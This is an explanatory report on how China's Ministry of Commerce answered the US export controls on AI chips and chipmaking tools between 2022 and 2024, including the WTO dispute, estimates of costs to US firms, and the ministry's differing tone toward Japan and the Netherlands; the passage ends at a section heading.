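# China's Ministry of Commerce statements on US AI chip controls, 2022 to 2024

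## The ministry, its ways of speaking, and the US rules it answered

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the country's trade policy. Between October 2022 and December 2024 it responded publicly to three large sets of US export controls, which forbid sellers to send certain goods abroad without a government licence. The controls covered the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote the rules and presented all three sets as a way to slow China's military modernisation. The ministry called them an abuse of security language to hold back Chinese companies.

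The ministry also runs export controls of its own. Its duties, listed in MOFCOM's *Mission*, include drafting and carrying out China's export control policy, issuing licences, negotiating with foreign governments and handling disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, covers dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It took effect on December 1, 2024, one day before the third set of US rules. Under the regulation, the ministry decides licence applications, normally within 45 working days. It also keeps a watchlist of foreign buyers whose use of Chinese goods it cannot verify and a control list of those it may cut off. With the State Council's approval, it can ban the export of a given item to a given country.

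A government white paper, China Services Info's *China's Export Controls*, describes a licence review in which the ministry consults other bodies, including the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the military's equipment department. So when a ministry spokesperson warns of "necessary measures", the ministry itself would draft and enforce them, but it could not act alone on a large matter.

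### Five ways of stating a position

The lightest form is a written answer on the ministry's website, in which a spokesperson replies to an unattributed question. MOFCOM used this format in October 2025 to object to new Entity List additions. The ministry's first response to the October 2022 rules also took this form. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) described an online statement that followed a request for comment.

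Named news outlets ask the questions at the ministry's regular press conference. On November 28, 2024, the Chinese outlet Cover asked about reports that Washington might add as many as 200 Chinese chip companies to a trade restriction list. According to the MOFCOM (2024) transcript, spokesperson He Yadong gave the usual objections, then warned that China would take necessary measures if the US insisted on escalating. The US issued its package of restrictions four days later.

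Remarks by the minister, Wang Wentao, to a foreign counterpart carry more weight, because he is speaking directly to someone who can change the policy. His American counterpart in these years was Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issued the chip rules. A WTO filing goes further still, because it is a legal claim that opens a formal procedure between governments. China filed one over the chip controls in December 2022.

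Of the ministry's statements, only its numbered announcements are directly binding. The ministry (MOFCOM) posts them under *Policies*, separately from its spokespeople's remarks. Chinese customs officers may not release controlled goods without the licence the ministry requires. The best-known example from this period is Announcement No. 46 of December 3, 2024. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series of Measures to Counter US Export Restrictions* (2024) summarises it as a ban on exports to the United States of several metals used in chipmaking.

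The ministry can use these forms together. In June 2026 its Security and Control Bureau added ten US organisations to the export control list by numbered announcement, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A MOFCOM spokesperson then explained in a written answer that the order was partly a response to Washington's expansion of its own list of "Chinese military companies".

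### The foreign ministry speaks separately, and often first

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is separate from the Ministry of Commerce and holds its own daily briefing. On October 8, 2022, the day after the US issued its first rules, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them an abuse of trade measures designed to maintain America's "technological hegemony", Reuters reported. The commerce ministry responded on October 10 and used the phrase "technological bullying", according to the unofficial translation quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022).

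Vocabulary is a poor guide to which ministry made a statement. In the remarks above, "hegemony" is Mao's word and "bullying" the commerce ministry's, but by October 14 Mao was also condemning "bullying practices in sci-tech" and the "overstretching of the national security concept", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022). In December 2024 a single China Daily article carried the foreign ministry's remarks and the commerce ministry's statement, which made much the same charges. This overlap can easily lead reporters to credit one ministry with the other's words. Only the date and the speaker's name safely identify the source. The distinction matters because the foreign ministry does not issue export licences or bans.

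### What the United States controlled, and why

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules of October 7, 2022 required licences for advanced computing chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to Chinese factories that made chips beyond certain thresholds. The thresholds were 16 or 14 nanometres or below for processors, 18 nanometres half-pitch or less for DRAM (working memory), and 128 layers or more for NAND flash (storage). BIS would presumptively deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. BIS argued that China used such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and logistics, and surveil its own citizens. Americans now also needed a licence to help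 such factories at all, and CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from a Washington think tank, counted three new rules that extended US control to goods made abroad.

The A100 processor from the American chip designer Nvidia exceeded those limits, so the company built the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with performance just below the limits. The rules of October 17, 2023 restricted those chips too. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the change. BIS dropped its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and added one for "performance density", which is roughly computing power divided by chip area. According to CSIS, a chip falls in the strictest tier if its total processing performance is 4,800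 or more, or if it is at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in the strictest tier. On 500 square millimetres, its density is 4 and it falls in a lower tier, where a seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the sale needed a licence.

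The 2023 package also required a licence for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It covered more types of chipmaking tool and put 13 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS justified the rules by citing "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, and named electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence among the uses it feared. *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argued that the package also aimed to limit what China could do with older DUV immersion lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. It described the United States as "the de facto regulator of the global semiconductor industry", which is close to the ministry's complaint.

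The third set, of December 2, 2024, covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data quickly to AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, among them toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two objectives, to slow China's development of AI that could "change the future of warfare" and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". BIS justified the second on security grounds too, arguing that China was building that industry at the expense of the US and its allies' security. Still, an aim that broad gives more support to the ministry's charge of economic containment than the chip thresholds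 of 2022 did.

### Two lists and a rule with a long reach

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence. The milder Unverified List names parties whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) explains that suppliers may still sell to these parties, but cannot use licence exceptions and must first obtain a statement from the listed party.

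On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and took nine off. BIS (2022) explained in the Federal Register that it had verified the nine but could not complete checks on the 31 "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control". It also said that if a host government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on the Unverified List, and that a further 60-day process could move the company to the Entity List. The ministry welcomed the nine removals as proof that cooperation worked, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022).

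That cooperation depends on Beijing as much as on the company. Article 38 of China's 2024 regulation forbids Chinese companies to accept a foreign government's export control inspection without the commerce ministry's consent. Since then, at least, the ministry has been able to block inspections that might end the listings it protests against.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Suppose a company in Malaysia builds an etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon, and sells it to a chip factory in China. The machine never passes through the United States. Under the December 2024 package, the seller would still need a licence from Washington if the machine is one of the types BIS specified, the seller knows it is going to China, and its control unit contains even one American chip. BIS set the threshold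 at "any amount" of US-origin integrated circuits. This example is hypothetical, but China Daily's *Washington abusing restrictive measures* (2024) pointed to tools made in Singapore and Malaysia.

The ministry calls the application of US rules outside the United States "long-arm jurisdiction". A Chinese compliance guide on a Shanghai government website, *企业出口管制和经济制裁风险评估实践指南*, traces the term to American law, where it first described the power of courts in one state to hear cases against people in another who had some "minimum contact" with the first. The guide objects that US agencies have kept lowering that minimum, to the point that clearing a payment in dollars can count, whereas international law generally requires a real and sufficient link.

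China has since adopted a similar power. Article 49 of the 2024 regulation lets the ministry apply Chinese controls to foreign-made goods that contain specified Chinese items or were produced with specified Chinese technology. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, the article was inspired by the US rules, with adaptations, and the Chinese trade outlet Laoyaoba (2024) called it a Chinese-style foreign direct product rule. As drafted, Article 49 provides that the ministry "may require" foreign companies to comply, while the US rule applies whenever a sale meets its conditions.

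### A vocabulary older than the chip rules

In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), Jinhua's new production, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of US suppliers. Those suppliers served the American military, so harm to their business also affected national security. The ministry attacked that link. It opposed the US "generalizing the concept of national security to abuse export control measures", in the translation in Caixin Global's *China Blasts U.S. for Using National Security Card to Disrupt Free Trade*. The version in TechNode's *China's Commerce ministry condemns U.S. for adding Fujian Jinhua into 'Entity List'* (2018) also includes an objection to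 "unilateral sanctions". The two ministries spoke in a familiar order. The foreign ministry's Lu Kang commented first, and later the same day came the commerce ministry's website statement, which Ma, Hu and Wang (2018) reported in *China asks US to treat chipmaker equitably*.

Five years later, on October 18, 2023, the ministry accused the US of generalising the concept of national security, abusing export controls and "unilateral bullying", according to CGTN's *China strongly opposes U.S. inclusion of Chinese firms on entity list* (2023). In April 2026 the ministry was still making the first two charges, this time against an export control bill in Congress. It used nearly the same wording for the listing of one memory maker as for a set of rules on AI chips worldwide, so a reader cannot judge from the wording how seriously it takes a given measure.

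Additions to the formula are more informative, but only if they are new. The phrase "economic coercion" stands out in the December 2024 statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024). But Xinhua's *China calls on countries to resist US economic coercion* (2024) shows that the ministry had already used it that July, about US pressure on Japan and the Netherlands.

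Translation hides some of the repetition. The Chinese verb 泛化 has been translated as "generalize", "overstretch", "overstate" and "expand". In Xinhua's English, the ministry accused Washington of "saying one thing and doing another", while the bilingual text from China Daily (2024) translates the same Chinese words as "talks a good game while doing the opposite". "Overstretch" is now the usual translation of 泛化. 新东方在线's *CATTI翻译备考重点词汇19* (2025), a study list for China's translators' exam, gives it as the standard translation, and the ministry uses it in its own recent English.

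| Chinese | English | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 泛化国家安全概念 | overstretching the concept of national security | using security as a pretext for trade restrictions |
| 滥用出口管制措施 | abusing export control measures | turning controls meant for military risks against commercial rivals |
| 单边霸凌行径 | unilateral bullying | using superior power to impose restrictions without other countries' agreement |
| 长臂管辖 | long-arm jurisdiction | applying US rules to companies outside the United States |
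| 经济胁迫 | economic coercion | using economic pressure to make companies or governments fall in line |
| 说一套做一套 | saying one thing and doing another | breaking assurances given in talks |
| 采取必要措施 | take necessary measures | a warning of retaliation that leaves the means and the date open |

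## From the first response to the October 2023 statement

The ministry's first response to the October 2022 rules began by crediting the nine removals from the Unverified List to joint efforts by both countries, but the rest was critical. On October 10, a ministry spokesperson called the 31 additions to the list and the new chip controls "an act of scientific and technological hegemony", Liu reported in China Daily. Export Compliance Daily quoted an unofficial translation that uses "technological bullying", apparently for the same phrase. The difference that week between the foreign ministry's "hegemony" and the commerce ministry's "bullying" may therefore be partly due to translation.

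The official also said the measures would hinder normal trade between Chinese and American companies, which was their purpose for the controlled goods. The official said they would undermine market rules and the international economic order, and China turned this charge into a legal complaint two months later. The official also predicted a threat to the stability of global supply chains, but China Daily reported no figures for this. Finally, the official said the measures would damage American exporters as well as Chinese buyers, and economists have since measured something close to that effect.

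The official urged Washington to abandon its practices immediately and treat companies from all countries fairly, and closed by appealing for an open global supply chain. China Daily reported no threat of a countermeasure.

The remark about cooperation had some basis. In December 2022 BIS removed another 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the Chinese government let American officials check how the companies used US goods, according to National Law Review's *Chips Chatter*. The two governments could exchange inspections for removals one company at a time, but they could not do this with the chip rules, because those applied to the whole country.

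### The case at the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, China requested consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO dispute, in the case known as DS615. The WTO's *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022), the Spanish text of the request, lists the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the regulations under it, the October 2022 rules, BIS's published answers to questions about those rules, and the way BIS introduced them. It does not list the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises domestic chip factories, although Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, described the case as a challenge to that law.

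China based its argument about motive on American sources. It cited the 2018 act, under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It also cited a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. By China's count, the US control list covers about 2,800 items and the international arrangements about 1,800. This evidence supports the charge of overstretching national security better than anything in the ministry's press statements. It does not prove that security was a pretext, because the act includes technological leadership in its idea of security.

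The legal claims rest on four WTO agreements. Most fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods.

| Provision | What it requires | China's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Any advantage for exports to one country must also go to like exports to every WTO member | Exports to China face rules that exports to other members do not |
| GATT Article XI:1 | No bans or quantitative limits on exports, including limits imposed through licences | BIS restricts sales to China through export licences |
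| GATT Article X:1 | Governments must publish trade rules promptly | BIS told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the requirement |
| GATT Article X:3 | Governments must apply trade rules uniformly, impartially and reasonably | Among other things, a majority of agencies can add a company to the Entity List, but only a unanimous vote can remove it |
| Investment measures agreement (TRIMs), Article 2 | No trade-related investment measures that breach GATT Article XI | The controls are such measures |
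| Intellectual property agreement (TRIPS), Article 28 | Patent owners may sell, transfer and license their patents | The controls stop them from doing so |
| Services agreement (GATS), Article VI | Rules affecting services must be reasonable and impartial, with prompt review of decisions | The limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories fail this test |

Nvidia's case illustrates the complaint about late publication. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence, effective immediately, to export some of its chips to China. BIS published the general rules six weeks later.

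In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) considers the Article I claim simple on its face but weakly supported by precedent, because apparently no WTO panel has applied that article to security-based export controls. Governments have litigated Article XI more often. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's restrictions on rare earth exports, they did not invoke Article I. China does not have to identify a particular sale that the US rules prevented, since a WTO member can challenge a rule as such. Jaffe finds it "a surprisingly close call" whether the controls breach Articles I and XI and whether the security exception would excuse them.

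### Who decides what counts as security

Adam Hodge, a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative, quickly replied that the controls were targeted national security actions and that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for discussing them (Reuters, carried by RTHK as *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs*, 2022). Washington nevertheless agreed to consultations in January 2023. Its letter described security issues as "political matters not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes. The US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated this reservation when she let Taiwan join the talks. Washington rejected Russia's request to join because of the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023).

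The American position depends on GATT Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action falls into one of a few categories. These include trade in goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" support the US view that each government judges for itself. But the categories would do little to limit governments if no one else could check whether an action belongs in one.

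Governments have argued about the limits of the security exception since 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences. It warned that the exception would have no limit if practically anything could count as "war potential". This is close to what the ministry now means by overstretching. Czechoslovakia lost the vote 17 to 1, and the other governments did not examine its discrimination claim.

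WTO panels have since moved partway towards the Czechoslovak position. In a 2019 case over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel left the definition of security interests largely to the government concerned, but it checked for good faith and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, and ruled for Russia. China had told the panel that it could review Russia's defence, but had urged "extreme caution" and stressed each government's discretion over its own security. A year later, another panel required a plausible link between the measure and the security interest. It found such a link for Saudi Arabia's restrictions on Qataris seeking legal help there, but not for its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television.

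The ruling most useful to China came on December 9, 2022, three days before China filed the chip case. China and three other countries had challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018. The United States invoked the security exception, but the panel did not find that it had acted in wartime or in an "emergency in international relations". The United States rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs. Foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin applied the ruling to the chip dispute, calling the exception "not a safe haven for unilateralism and protectionism", according to Asia News Network's *China's chip suit at WTO aims to safeguard supply chains*.

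The lesson of the steel ruling applies only partly to chips. That ruling depended on whether there was an emergency, and the American complaint was about a worldwide glut of metal. For chips, the United States could instead rely on the military supply category, because BIS argues that China uses them to develop weapons. A panel would then have to decide whether selling a processor to a Chinese cloud company "indirectly" supplies the army. This question is much harder than the one about steel, and no panel has answered it.

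China's WTO case may not reach a panel soon. As of Jaffe's 2026 article, it had not gone beyond consultations. China revised its request for consultations in February 2023 and expanded it that September. A document list from the WTO Center in Taiwan shows that China expanded the request again on January 10, 2025, five weeks after the December 2024 US package. If consultations fail, China may ask for a panel, but a victory would have little practical value because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, leaving some disputes without a final ruling. A strict reading of Article XI could also be used against the ministry's own export licensing. In 2025 the ministry opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US chip measures, including the export controls, and described the measures as containment of China's high-tech industries.

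### The word "weaponizing"

The charge that Washington "weaponizes" trade came from China's foreign ministry, not the commerce ministry. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning made it about the chip rules on October 8, 2022, two days before the commerce ministry responded, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. She repeated it in September 2024, when the United States restricted exports of quantum computing and chipmaking technology, Yeni Safak reported.

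The commerce ministry's best-known use of "weaponizing" concerned a US ban on telecoms equipment rather than chip controls. On December 1, 2022, its spokesperson Shu Jueting responded to the US telecoms regulator's ban on approvals of new equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Zhong (2022) reported in *China urges US not to weaponize trade issues* that the ministry urged Washington to stop "politicizing and weaponizing economic and trade issues". The wording is China Daily's paraphrase, not a direct quotation from Shu.

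China's delegation to the WTO came closer to using the phrase about chips. According to Kanth, the delegation told the WTO's goods council on November 24, 2022, that China "opposes the politicization and weaponization" of economic, trade and scientific exchanges, in a speech that also attacked the chip controls. The commerce ministry handles China's WTO disputes, so the phrase was familiar there.

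The word "weaponizing" does not appear in the English reports of the ministry's chip statements from October 2022, October 2023 and December 2023, or in the ministry's own transcript from July 2023. The reports are translations and summaries, so the Chinese originals may have used it. In later English texts the ministry seems to prefer milder terms. When Washington withdrew a standing authorisation for the Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix in 2025, the ministry objected that Washington had "turned export controls into a tool". In 2026, after US officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the ministry opposed "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade. It did use "weaponizing" in July 2026, in published remarks about American restrictions on research cooperation.

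### From complaint to warning

By the summer of 2023, the US government was preparing to tighten the rules. At the ministry's press conference on July 6, the Chinese outlet The Paper asked about reports of new limits on AI chips and about American companies' fear of a "permanent loss of opportunities for US industry". Shu Jueting replied that the United States was "deliberately splitting the global semiconductor market" and that American businesses' worries showed the attempt would backfire.

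According to the English transcript (MOFCOM, 2023), she added that China, the world's largest semiconductor market, "sells around 1/3 of chips around the world". She was arguing that foreign chipmakers had a great deal of business to lose, so she almost certainly meant that about a third of the world's chips are sold in China, not that China supplies them.

Shu made no threat over AI chips. But reporters at the same press conference asked about the export licences that the ministry had announced three days earlier for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. She denied that the measure targeted any country.

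The ministry responded more firmly to the October 2023 rules. In its October 18 statement, it repeated much of what it had said before. It again said that the controls damaged market rules and the economic order and threatened supply chains, and it closed with the same appeal for a supply chain that is secure, stable, smooth, efficient, open and inclusive. CGTN's version of the statement is slightly more specific about the disruption and mentions trade in "chips, equipment, materials and components".

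Other wording changed in 2023. China Daily's 2022 report does not mention overstretching national security, although the ministry had used the charge since at least 2018. *MOC slams new chip restrictions by US* (Wang, 2023) puts it first, ahead of the charge of bullying. The bullying charge looks new compared with the "hegemony" in China Daily's 2022 report, but much less so compared with the other translation of that year's statement. In 2022 the ministry had spoken of harm to American exporters' "legitimate commercial interests". In 2023 it said that US chip companies had "suffered huge losses" and that companies in other countries had suffered too.

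The demand also became more specific. In 2022 the ministry wanted Washington to abandon its practices and treat companies fairly, while in 2023 it wanted the export controls on semiconductors removed without delay. The most important change came in the last sentence, where the ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests. That phrase appears in China Daily and in the Associated Press' *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023), while Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023) leaves out "all". The ministry did not commit to any particular measure, but it already had one available, since Chinese exporters had needed its licence to sell gallium and germanium abroad from August 1.

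The warning had softened by December. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had called for restricting China's access to semiconductors and other cutting-edge technology, and on December 7 a reporter asked the ministry about her remarks. Spokesperson He Yadong cited the two presidents' recent agreement in San Francisco to manage competition responsibly, and said he hoped US departments would carry out what the presidents had agreed. Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. export control abuse, mutual investment restrictions* (2023) reports that he promised to follow the effects of the measures closely and defend China's interests, but it does not include the phrase "necessary measures". Instead, he stressed his prediction that the controls would not stop China's development and would only make American companies "lose the Chinese market".

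### What the controls cost American companies

American industry shared part of this complaint. *China flays new US curbs on chip exports* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2023) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, criticised the October 2023 rules. An industry lobby has its own reasons to emphasise losses, so independent measurement is more useful.

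*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its export control lists. It matches a hand-collected set of 732 listed Chinese organisations with data on which companies supplied which, and compares the affected suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry.

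The estimated damage to share prices is based on abnormal returns, the part of a price movement that the wider market does not explain. If the market's movement implied a 1% rise and a supplier's shares fell by 1.5%, the abnormal return would be minus 2.5%, which was the average after a listing. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending to them.

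The details fit He Yadong's prediction fairly well. The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the law required, but they also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign companies outside the controls. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers also performed worse.

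The study is good evidence that export controls can cause American companies substantial losses. It is weaker evidence for the ministry's October 2023 statement, because it measures the effect of additions to the lists, many of them made years before the October 2022 chip rules, and not the effect of those rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, did not make this distinction when it attributed the $130 billion to "the new controls". A fall in market value also reflects investors' estimates of future profits, which are not the same as lost sales. The figure covers suppliers in many industries, so it does not show how much of the loss fell on chipmakers.

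The US government argues that security justifies the cost. In December 2022 Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, defended further restrictions as a way to deny China technology for "military modernization and human rights abuses". According to CEPA, after the evidence of losses appeared, the Biden administration continued to defend the controls and promised to extend them.

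A loss of $130 billion does not refute that argument. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a dominant country gains overall from export controls that hurt some of its own companies, and a model in which broad semiconductor restrictions raise that country's welfare. They also point out that nobody has systematically weighed the costs against the security benefits. The ministry has a fair case that the controls hurt American companies, but its statements do not address whether the security benefits to Washington justify that harm.

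## Criticism of Japan and the Netherlands for following the US

After the American controls of October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy many advanced chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands. According to Silicon UK's *China Urges Japan To Drop Chip Export Restrictions*, these two countries and the United States are the only ones with manufacturers of the advanced machines that print microchips.

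The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines and, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), has a near monopoly on the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV sales to China have been restricted since 2019, so the best machines ASML could offer Chinese customers were its deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion systems. A Beijing analyst quoted in Global Times' *China, Netherlands maintain communications on chip tool export control* (2023) estimated that ASML sold about 80 DUV machines a year to China, which made up around 15% of its revenue.

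Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines for other steps, such as coating silicon with thin films and etching patterns into them. In 2023 China imported $10.3 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *Japan's proposed export curbs will cause big impact, undermine global supply chain* (2024). That was 30% of China's imports of such equipment, more than from any other country.

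### The new licence requirements

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed controls on 23 types of equipment on March 31, 2023. It issued the final rules on May 23, and they took effect on July 23, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Eleven items are for deposition, which lays down thin films. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists four more for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

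Japan's rules cover exports to every country, but the procedure is easier for some. Trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that general licences are not available for exports to around 160 countries, including China. A Japanese company therefore needs an individual licence to sell a listed machine to China.

The Dutch government published its rules on June 30, 2023, and they took effect on September 1. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) lists lithography machines above certain specifications, three kinds of equipment for growing or depositing thin layers, and related software and technology. The list also includes EUV pellicles, the films that keep dust off the master pattern, and the equipment that makes them. According to Li's *China firmly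 opposes the Netherlands taking new export controls on semiconductors*, ASML said the lithography rules applied to its NXT:2000i and later immersion systems.

On September 7, 2024, the Dutch licence requirement expanded to cover two less advanced immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, according to TechNode's *China calls on the Netherlands to uphold market principles* (2024). Both governments stressed that they were requiring licences, not banning exports. But the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for 2023 shipments of two newer models, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

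### Accusations for Japan

China's commerce ministry objected to Japan's planned export restrictions while Tokyo was still collecting public comments on them. On April 4, 2023, it described the measures as "essentially harmful acts against China under the coercion of a certain country", according to the China Daily report in Asia News Network's *China concerned about Japan's planned export restrictions* (2023). The ministry pointed out that China was the largest export market for Japanese chipmaking equipment, and threatened "decisive measures" if Japan insisted on obstructing cooperation.

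The ministry's response to the final rules on May 23 blamed Japan alone. Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) does not mention coercion. The ministry called the controls an abuse and complained that Tokyo had disregarded the industry's reasonable demands, after Chinese trade associations objected and some Japanese companies expressed concern.

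Three days later Wang Wentao, the commerce minister, raised the controls with Nishimura at a meeting of Asia-Pacific trade ministers in Detroit. He said Japan's insistence on them "severely violates international economic and trade rules", according to Global Times' *Commerce minister urges Japan to stop abusing semiconductor export controls* (2023). He also condemned the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Japan, for attacking China, and said he hoped Japan would "correct its perception of China".

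In April 2024 Japan proposed export controls on four more technologies related to semiconductors or quantum computing. Caixin's *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Disrupt Global Supply Chain, Ministry Says* (2024) reported that the change could take effect as early as July, after a public consultation. China's Ministry of Commerce said on April 29 that the plan would "harm others without benefiting itself". It again told Japan to correct its "wrong practices" and promised "necessary measures", according to CGTN's *China blasts Japan's planned export controls on semiconductors* (2024).

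### Requests for the Netherlands

The ministry responded to the Dutch rules on July 1, 2023, less than six weeks after its statement on Japan's final rules. Readers can compare Xinhua's English report on Japan point by point with its report on the Netherlands, *China urges Netherlands not to abuse export control* (2023).

| | Japan, May 23, 2023 | Netherlands, July 1, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Firm opposition to Japan's controls | "Dissatisfaction" with the Dutch controls, firm opposition to US conduct |
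| Abuse of export controls | An accusation: Japan's measure is an abuse | A request: the Dutch should not abuse such measures |
| Demand | "Immediately correct its wrong practices" | Respect market principles and "the spirit of the contract" |
| Role of the United States | Not mentioned | Coerces other countries and sacrifices its allies' interests |
| Warning | China "reserves the right to take measures" | None |

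Spokesperson Shu Jueting was milder still on August 31, the day before the Dutch rules took effect. She said the two countries were in contact and hoped "all parties including the Netherlands" would respect contracts and take an objective and fair position. On September 8, 2024, after the Dutch added the two less advanced machines to their controls, the ministry largely repeated its July 2023 statement. Xinhua's *China expresses dissatisfaction with Netherlands export control expansion* (2024) again reports dissatisfaction with the Dutch and firm opposition to American coercion, but no threat.

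The ministry was angrier in early 2024, but mainly at Washington. On January 11, ten days after ASML disclosed the lost licence, Wang raised US restrictions on "third-party exports of lithography machines" in a call with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to the ministry statement Cash quoted for Reuters. Discussing controls on chipmaking tools the same day, Shu said the United States had "instrumentalized and weaponized export controls" and had intervened in trade between companies in other countries, according to CGTN's *China slams U.S. interference in lithography machine exports to China* (2024). She promised "necessary measures", but asked the Dutch only to respect the spirit of contracts.

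On March 27 Wang met the visiting Dutch trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen. According to MOFCOM's *Minister Wang Wentao met with Dutch Trade Minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen*, Wang called the Netherlands "a reliable economic and trade partner" and asked it to support "the fulfillment of contractual obligations by Dutch companies". Van Leeuwen replied that Dutch controls targeted no country and were based on "an independent assessment".

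The difference in tone has exceptions. Wang also said he was "strongly dissatisfied" with Japan's decision, as Silicon UK reported after the Detroit talks, so that phrase alone does not indicate a softer approach. On June 30, 2023, the Chinese embassy in The Hague called the Dutch rules "an abuse of export control measures" and told the government to "immediately correct its wrongdoings", according to CGTN's *China firmly opposes Netherlands' export measures for semiconductor equipment* (2023). This wording was close to what the commerce ministry had said about Japan in May. The ministry did not repeat it about the Dutch the next day, which suggests that it chose the milder wording deliberately.

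In reported statements from 2023 and 2024, the ministry referred to "Dutch companies", "enterprises" and "lithography machines". Journalists supplied the names ASML and Tokyo Electron, which do not appear in the quotations from the ministry. *China voices concern over chip curbs in call with Raimondo*, a Bloomberg story carried by AJOT, could suggest otherwise because it describes Wang's "grave concerns" as being about American pressure on ASML. However, the sentence Reuters quoted from the ministry's statement mentions only third parties.

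### Why the tone differed

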